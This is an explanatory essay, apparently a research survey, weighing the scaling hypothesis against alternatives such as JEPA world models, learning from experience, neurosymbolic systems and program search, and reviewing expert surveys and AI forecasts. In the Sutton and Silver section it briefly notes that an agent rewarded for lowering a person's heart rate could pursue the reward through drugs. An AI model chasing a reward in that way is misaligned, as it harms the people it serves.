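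Patel's more basic objection is that people compress their working experience rather than remember it word for word, and he thinks the compression helps them generalise. He has compared using notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks saved notes, small added matrices and occasional retraining would be enough for a model to learn a user's preferences, though he agrees that they don't allow radical changes.

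A model can also keep learning while it is in use. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues (2025) had a model with 3 billion parameters keep training on its input as it read. Its predictions improved with longer inputs as much as those of a model with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at finding an exact detail from earlier in the text.

The best evidence that models can learn from long inputs is still a 2024 Google experiment. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, in an input of about 250,000 tokens. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on long inputs when they asked questions whose answers shared few words with the relevant passage, so that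 models couldn't find it by matching words. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on short inputs to 70% at 32,000 tokens. Both results are old for this field. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC's games when OpenAI's own software managed its context, which suggests that newer models can learn a lot in a session if that software keeps the right information.

Translating from a book, however, tests whether a model can use knowledge that someone has already organised. A job also requires the model to learn from its own mistakes what it should be doing. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents received their reviewers' criticisms in the input and mostly responded with caveats.

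A direct test would be to give copies of one model the same real job for six months. One copy would start afresh every day, one would keep its full history or notes, and one would also have its parameters updated from the work. New employees would do the job alongside them. Every month, the copies and the employees would get new tasks that depend on lessons from earlier months, including lessons that nobody had written down.

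Long context would be a good substitute for continual learning if the copy with the history kept improving at about the same rate as the employees, and updating the parameters added little. It would not be a good substitute if that copy levelled off after a few weeks or began repeating mistakes from the first month. The result would also need to hold in jobs unlike programming, because models have had so much practice at programming that they may have little left to learn at work.

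## What do the critics want to build instead?

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies because they expect language models to fall short of general intelligence, and investors have given them billions of dollars to try other approaches. Some want to build systems that learn from video or from their own actions, using less text or none. Others want to combine neural networks with programs and explicit rules.

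### LeCun: predicting summaries of the data

Yann LeCun's objection to predicting tokens starts from a difference between text and video. A language model can represent uncertainty about the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

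A model could output one predicted frame instead, but then training pushes it towards a blurry average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to step one metre left or one metre right. Predicting "right" gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. Predicting that the pedestrian stays in the middle always gives an error of 1, so it scores better even though the pedestrian never stays there. Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible outcome, but they still have to generate all its visual detail, including every leaf and shadow.

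LeCun's company makes the same complaint in AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026): data from cameras and other sensors is continuous, noisy and often unpredictable, so generating it works badly. In 2022 he proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing data and never has to draw it. As Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, explain, such a model can concentrate on the path of a moving object and ignore the position of each blade of grass. They trained theirs on over a million hours of video to minimise

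$$\left\lVert P(\Delta, E(x))-\mathrm{sg}\left(\bar E(y)\right)\right\rVert_1$$

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with some patches removed. The encoder, E, turns x into vectors. The predictor, P, uses those vectors and Δ, the positions of the missing patches, to predict the vectors for those patches. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted vectors and the target vectors, which come from a second encoder, Ē.

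A JEPA can meet this objective without learning anything about the videos, because it produces its own targets. A language model's targets are tokens that somebody wrote, so training can't change them. If both of the JEPA's encoders gave the same vector for every video, the predictor would only have to repeat it, and the loss would be zero. Researchers call this *collapse*. *MA-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to groups of agents, notes that practical versions therefore need extra protection against it.

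V-JEPA 2 has two protections. The "sg" in the formula stands for stop-gradient, so backpropagation treats the targets as fixed and can't make them easier to predict. The second encoder's parameters are a running average of the first encoder's, so the targets change slowly. These protections work in practice, although encoding every input as the same vector would still give a perfect loss.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) penalises collapse directly. Its loss is the prediction error plus a weighted penalty called SIGReg, which is high unless the vectors are spread out like a bell curve in every direction. Identical vectors have no spread, so their penalty is high. The method has one weight to tune, compared with six for the only earlier system trained in one go from pixels. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours.

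### From watching to planning

A model that fills in missing video can't yet control anything, because it hasn't learned what effects its actions would have. Assran and colleagues therefore froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, along with the robot's movements. They specify a task with a picture of the desired result. The software uses the predictor to test many sequences of movements and looks for the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture's representation. The robot makes the first movement in that sequence, and the software then plans again from the new camera image.

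They tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data and compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy movements from human demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup to a point | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box to a point | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
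| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but most of the differences are too large to be luck. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. It took four minutes to choose each movement and never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while evaluating ten times as many options. This supports LeCun's view that generating every detail is a wasteful way to plan, though apparently nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so there might be a better way to plan with it.

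The robot had a good deal of help. For picking up and placing, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Without the extra pictures, the software would have had to plan much further ahead, and errors in its predictions build up over longer plans. LeCun has often said that language models fail because small errors accumulate from one token to the next, but his own planners have a similar problem.

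*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMI Labs and several universities, stacks several JEPAs to try to reduce the number of plans the software has to consider. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below and passes its predictions down as intermediate goals. As a rough illustration, with ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹⁶ plans of 16 steps. If an upper level first chooses four intermediate goals from ten options each, and a lower level then plans four steps to reach each goal, the software has to consider only about 50,000 plans.

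In a simulation of a four-legged robot crossing a maze, the success rate rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The upper levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the position of its legs. LeCun's theory predicts this, because nobody can forecast a leg's position many steps ahead. On a block-pushing task, adding a third level made performance much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it.

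Real robot videos posed a more fundamental problem. The room is easy to predict because it hardly changes, whereas the arm's movement depends on what the robot does next. The encoder therefore represented the room and discarded the robot, which made it useless for planning. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training the network to infer the action that came between two successive representations. With that change, the plans matched recorded human demonstrations more closely with two levels than with one, but the team has not yet tried them on a physical robot.

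So "ignore what you can't predict" is not a safe rule by itself. The unpredictable information may be what matters, and the researchers had to add a training signal to stop the encoder from discarding it. I think this is a more serious objection to JEPA than its modest results so far.

Another limit is that changing what a model predicts doesn't remove the need for varied data. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that a JEPA with SIGReg recovers the true variables behind its data, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell curve and the data covers the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the model recovered the joint angles almost perfectly when the arm had explored all its positions. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the model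 explained no more than half of the variation. The taxi model that learned only from the shortest routes had the same weakness.

This approach still benefits from scale. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on video from 12 kinds of robot, and found that error fell predictably as compute increased. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters and more than 10²² FLOP of training could solve tasks that involved handling objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped things. The paper comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents it as AMI Labs' work.

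Others still think generating the data is worthwhile. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that produces up to a minute of video and, according to the company, keeps improving with more compute. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, combines the approaches by predicting an internal representation and then turning it back into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) says this lets people check the prediction against what happens.

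LeCun acknowledges that language models are useful, especially for writing code. But systems built on his alternative have so far moved cups and crossed simulated mazes, while language models have solved open problems in mathematics. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop his approach. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company would start with fundamental research and would not have a product quickly.

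### Sutton and Silver: learning from experience

While LeCun's models learn mostly by watching, Rich Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, want agents that learn mostly by acting. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can bring a system to a competent human level in many subjects, but that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Silver and Sutton propose agents that keep learning for years, act through software and sensors, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

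The reward would also come from those consequences. Someone who eats a cake can discover that the recipe works, even if an expert would have rejected it on reading it because it looked wrong. The reward could be exam results for a user who wants to learn Spanish, or a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken for one who wants to get fit.

Sutton went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that a language model has no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world. He also argued that it has no ground truth. A model trained on a plumber's advice about a leaking tap learns what the plumber wrote but not whether the leak stopped, which an agent would find out by trying the repair. In Sutton's view, knowledge has to be about what will happen, so a system that only learns what people would say has nothing to test its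 beliefs against.

Patel replied that imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. A pretrained model succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. Once training rewards correct proofs or working programs, the model also has a goal and a ground truth, at least for those tasks. Sutton's objection is strong against pretraining alone but much weaker against the moderate version of the scaling hypothesis.

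He could answer that the human starting point will eventually become a hindrance. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and beat the earlier program 100–0. AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess, played 44 million training games and then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, in a 1,000-game match with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws.

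But these games have exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can run millions of games in a few hours. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier systems of this kind never extended to open-ended problems in the real world. An agent learning to run a business can't make 44 million attempts. Even driving, which has fairly clear goals, takes a lot of practice. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Learning from experience therefore needs the same breakthrough in sample efficiency that language models do, and perhaps needs it more.

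Rewards from the world can mislead an agent too. An agent rewarded for lowering a person's resting heart rate could recommend regular exercise, but it could also recommend certain drugs. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback correct the reward as the agent learns. This should help with mistakes that users notice.

Sutton's own design for such an agent is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which he presented in 2025. An *option* is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door". The agent would repeat a cycle:

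1. It finds features of its situation that seem useful, such as whether a kettle is hot.
2. It sets itself the problem of bringing each of those features about.
3. It learns an option that solves each problem, and a model of what happens when it uses that option.
4. It plans with these larger steps, then keeps the features that proved useful and replaces the others.

OaK doesn't need people to choose its intermediate goals, whereas V-JEPA 2 did. But OaK is mostly a plan, and it needs networks that can learn indefinitely. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary networks can't. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved distinguishing two kinds of image. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The networks were getting worse at learning new things, which is different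 from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a network has already learned. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units largely prevented the decline.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about his plans, puts the company's first funding round at around a billion dollars. In their essay, he and Sutton are less hostile to language models than Sutton was in the interview. They even count DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early success for learning from experience. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

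### Marcus: networks combined with symbols

Gary Marcus wants to build *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with traditional software, and he counts AlphaProof as one. He thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying a rule to every case, as with his network that couldn't copy odd numbers. Traditional software applies rules exactly but can't cope with anything its programmers didn't anticipate.

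AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, shows how this can work. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. A symbolic program first derives everything that follows from the given facts. If that isn't enough, a language model suggests something to add to the diagram, such as the midpoint of the third side. The line from the opposite corner to that midpoint splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and the symbolic program can then finish the proof.

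On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the symbolic program solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model's suggestions. AlphaProof handled other kinds of problem by searching for proofs in Lean, which checked every step. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

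A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit and without a symbolic prover. Explicit symbols were not necessary at this level, although Lean still makes it possible to trust enormous proofs. The hybrid approach also depends on a suitable set of rules, which exists for geometry but not for tasks such as planning a wedding.

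Marcus argued in 2025 that a language model that writes and runs code already counts as neurosymbolic, and that AI companies had quietly proved him right by giving their models the tools to do this. He has a point, since a Python interpreter applies rules to symbols exactly. But the interpreter is ordinary software that has existed for decades, and models learned to use it through the same training as everything else. By that standard, a language model with a calculator is neurosymbolic too. This hardly seems a defeat for the moderate version of the scaling hypothesis, which always allowed for ordinary engineering.

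Running code also doesn't fully resolve Marcus's original worry. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a model that misunderstood the question could write a program to calculate 44 + 58 + 88 − 5. The program would do the arithmetic correctly and still return the wrong answer, 185. Marcus also wants symbols inside the system, in the form of explicit facts and models of the world that it can consult and update. No system of that kind has come close to handling as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

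### Chollet: searching for programs

François Chollet, who left Google and co-founded the laboratory Ndea, wants to build a system that writes a new program for each unfamiliar problem. For an ARC puzzle, it would look for a short program that turns the first grid into the second in every example, then run that program on the new grid.

The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 30 basic operations, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ programs of ten steps. Chollet wants a neural network to suggest which ones to try. If it narrowed the choice to three operations at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain. But if the right operation were among those three only 90% of the time, the search would miss the correct program about two times in three. He also wants the system to save useful pieces of programs, so that later searches start with better building blocks.

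Some of the best evidence for this idea comes from language models. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This solved far more puzzles than asking the model directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each version and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Like reinforcement learning with a checker, this approach works only when software can measure which program is better.

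Reasoning models may already do what Chollet proposes. When o3 did well on ARC in December 2024, he suggested that it was searching through programs written in ordinary language, with each chain of reasoning serving as a program. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. If he was right, his diagnosis of earlier models was sound, but the companies he criticised had found their own way to fix the problem.

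### Sutskever: a diagnosis without a published method

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars without releasing a product. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but with far more practice.

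He hinted that people learn efficiently partly because they can judge how well they are doing long before they see a final result, and that emotions may help them do so. He said he had ideas about how to make machines generalise better but wouldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess his method. His call for a return to research also differs less from the leading companies' approach than it sounds, since OpenAI attributed the sharp fall in its models' loss in 2026 to long-term research as well as compute.

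### What each programme rejects

The critics are often grouped together as opponents of scaling, but they object to different parts of the language-model route.

| | Text as the main data | Predicting raw data as the main objective | Parameters fixed after training | Vectors as the only medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | rejects | rejects | wants lasting memory | accepts |
| Sutton and Silver | reject | reject | reject | mostly accept |
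| Marcus | thinks it insufficient | thinks it insufficient | not his main concern | rejects |
| Chollet | not his main concern | rejects | wants a new program for each task | rejects |
| Sutskever | not disclosed | not disclosed | wants learning on the job | not disclosed |

Even prediction has more support among the critics than the second column shows. LeCun still trains models to predict, but they predict representations. In lecture slides on the history of AI, Sutton defines knowing something as being able to predict experience. Both men want a model that predicts what an agent's actions will do, and they differ mainly over how much of that model the agent can learn by watching.

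Nearly all of these programmes would still scale up learning over numerical representations. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are transformers that turn patches of video into vectors, and gradient descent sets their parameters. RoboJEPA has its own scaling law. OaK would learn its features and predictions as adjustable numbers, and Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* remains the best-known argument for methods that improve with more computation. These researchers deny that language models are the right thing to scale, but they do not dispute the most cautious version of the scaling hypothesis.

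Marcus and Chollet depart further from learning over numerical representations, because in their systems a readable program handles part of the computation. A computer stores a program as numbers too, but it can't improve one by gradient descent. Raising a network's parameter from 0.50 to 0.51 usually changes its output slightly, whereas changing one character of a program often breaks it. A system that learns programs therefore has to search through separate candidate programs. Both men would still use a trained network to guide that search or interpret the input, so they want programs in addition to learned vectors.

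## How have experts' predictions about scaling held up?

Supporters and critics of scaling have been making predictions for years, and some can now be checked. Researchers more broadly have also answered several surveys, though their answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### What researchers say when asked

The survey that critics quote most is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of its 475 respondents were academics and a fifth were students. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

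"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as being about language models. This hardly matters, since anyone who doubts that scaling every current approach would be enough must also doubt it for language models alone. The words "scaling up" matter more. Improving a method isn't the same as scaling it up, so a respondent who expected today's methods to succeed after years of ordinary improvement could truthfully answer "unlikely". It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models, then only months old, as a current approach. The result therefore shows wide doubt about the boldest version of the scaling hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence of doubt about the moderate version.

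The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents answered questions only on the themes they chose. About 55% chose the questions on reasoning, and 62% of those thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Four months after AAAI published these results, language models reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad without a symbolic prover.

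The research group AI Impacts instead asks researchers to predict dates. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and they analysed 1,580 responses. The survey asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

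| Survey | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If forecasters use the evidence well, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. These dates have moved earlier three times in a row, which suggests that the earlier respondents underestimated progress, though different people answered each time. Sarma and colleagues cite an older finding that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever you ask them. The dates from the last two surveys fall in that range, so 2042 may partly reflect the same habit.

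Respondents who estimated when machines could automate every occupation gave 2098, and the organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. They also think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date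 is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so the chance of AGI by 2050 on these figures is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Even so, superforecasters seem to have become less sceptical. In 2022 a group of 33 gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, though the definition they used also required some robotics.

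The newest and smallest survey is by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. At least 18% must therefore have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is no more than five years away.

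O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions at all, because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. This objection is reasonable for predictions about dates like 2050. Forecasts over a year or two are more useful because you can check them.

### Forecasts with a clear test

Forecasters who made numerical predictions have often underestimated progress. In August 2021, forecasters working for the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, would be about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

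The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected the best 80% time horizon measured by METR to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the expected growth had appeared in less than three weeks.

In 2025 the same institute asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that it passed their checks. The proof came 14 years before the forecast's deadline, which counts against the pessimists, although they could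 reply that the Clay Institute has not yet accepted it and that Alpöge chose the approach.

### Claims made in public

Well-known people on both sides have usually been less precise.

| Claim | Date | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | None given | Too vague to score |
| Yann LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | January 2022 | Ask a model | Wrong by 2023 |
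| Bryan Caplan, an economist: no AI will reliably get As in his exams before 2029 | January 2023 | His own marking | Looked wrong by March 2023, when GPT-4 got an A |
| Bill Gates: GPT technology may have reached a plateau with GPT-4 | October 2023 | GPT-5 against GPT-4 | Wrong |
| Marcus: no massive advance in 2024, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | March 2024 | End of 2024 | Mixed: no GPT-5, but o1 and o3 |
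| Elon Musk: AI will be vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2020 | July 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: GPT-5 will be a big step up from GPT-4 | June 2024 | GPT-5 against GPT-4 | Right, but a small step up from o3 |
| Dario Amodei: AGI could come as early as 2026 | October 2024 | None given | Too vague to score |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | September 2025 | Too vague to score: whose code? |
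| Amodei: AI will replace the work of all software developers within a year | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang: AGI is here | September 2026 | None given | Too vague to score |

A list like this overrepresents spectacular mistakes, because people collect their opponents' errors and forget the dull predictions that came true. Still, sceptics have often been wrong about what models can't do, probably partly because a single model's success disproves such a claim and developers improve models on thousands of tasks at once. Supporters have often got dates wrong because they tend to assume too quickly that a model that passes a test can do the related job, when a model can pass a professional exam long before it can do a professional's work for a month without help.

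GPT-4.5 is the clearest disappointment for people who expected larger pretraining runs to be enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Microsoft had expected OpenAI's next big model, codenamed Orion, around the middle of that year. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was less capable than the older o1. GPT-5 was a big improvement, as predicted, but it relied more on training after pretraining, which was not how many supporters had expected the improvement to come.

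People who predicted a stall after GPT-4 were partly right, because the loss of OpenAI's models hardly fell until 2026. But the models' abilities kept improving over that period, apparently mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Did the sceptics change their claims?

On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022, Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 had handled such questions easily a year after LeCun's prediction. GPT-4 can't have learned the answer from the podcast during pretraining, because nearly all its training text was written before September 2021. It was also trained on some images, but text-only models can answer the question too.

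According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun argued more broadly in May 2026 that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without training for them. His earlier claim that the information was missing from text was wrong, though he can fairly say that he always held the broader view and that the table was only an illustration. The broader claim is much harder to test, because people can always argue about whether a problem was really new.

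Marcus has changed his wording less. In his 2022 essay, he described scaling laws as observations that might not hold forever, and complained that larger models still lacked real comprehension. In an October 2025 talk quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he again compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend in chip density, and said that for 25 years people had promised to fix the problems "with a little bit more data". He can point to the flat losses of 2023 to 2025, and to the tools and reinforcement learning that companies added. However, few readers of a headline about deep learning hitting a wall would have expected neural networks to solve open problems in mathematics four years later.

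### Did the supporters?

In October 2025, after his deadline for AI to write 90% of code had passed, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, a restriction his original statement hadn't included. His more cautious claim in October 2024 that AGI "could come as early as 2026", later quoted by Barfield of AFP, would have been compatible with almost any outcome. He made a much stronger prediction at Davos in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two.

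Brockman said in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He described a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By September he was saying "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Huang gave a definition or test. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so Brockman may have been responding to new evidence. But that October, OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks, well short of the system he described in the spring.

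The best-documented changes in forecasts are those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI systems rapidly speeding up AI research during 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 by then. The group kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and to avoid the trouble of changing it.

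A forecast's most likely year can be far from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is after 2029. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers exaggerated the change in its forecast by comparing its old most likely year with its new median.

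*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also shows real changes in the group's forecasts. Members moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes the group's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The group publishes each change with a date, so anyone can check it, though critics may see the changes as merely following the news.

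Critics also accuse supporters of stretching the word "scaling" to cover reinforcement learning and longer reasoning after larger pretraining runs gave disappointing results. The criticism is fair to anyone who used pretraining curves alone to predict general intelligence, but not to Branwen, who in 2020 already expected reinforcement learning to play a part.

Definitions of AGI have also become stricter, which favours the sceptics. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said in The Decoder, as many critics would, that models still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. But he added that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago.

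Both sides have money or reputations at stake. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told AFP that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun's company depends on investors who expect language models to fall short.

Some better tests are due by the end of 2027. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. The tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses, so Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also sets a clear test, defining an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading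 company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
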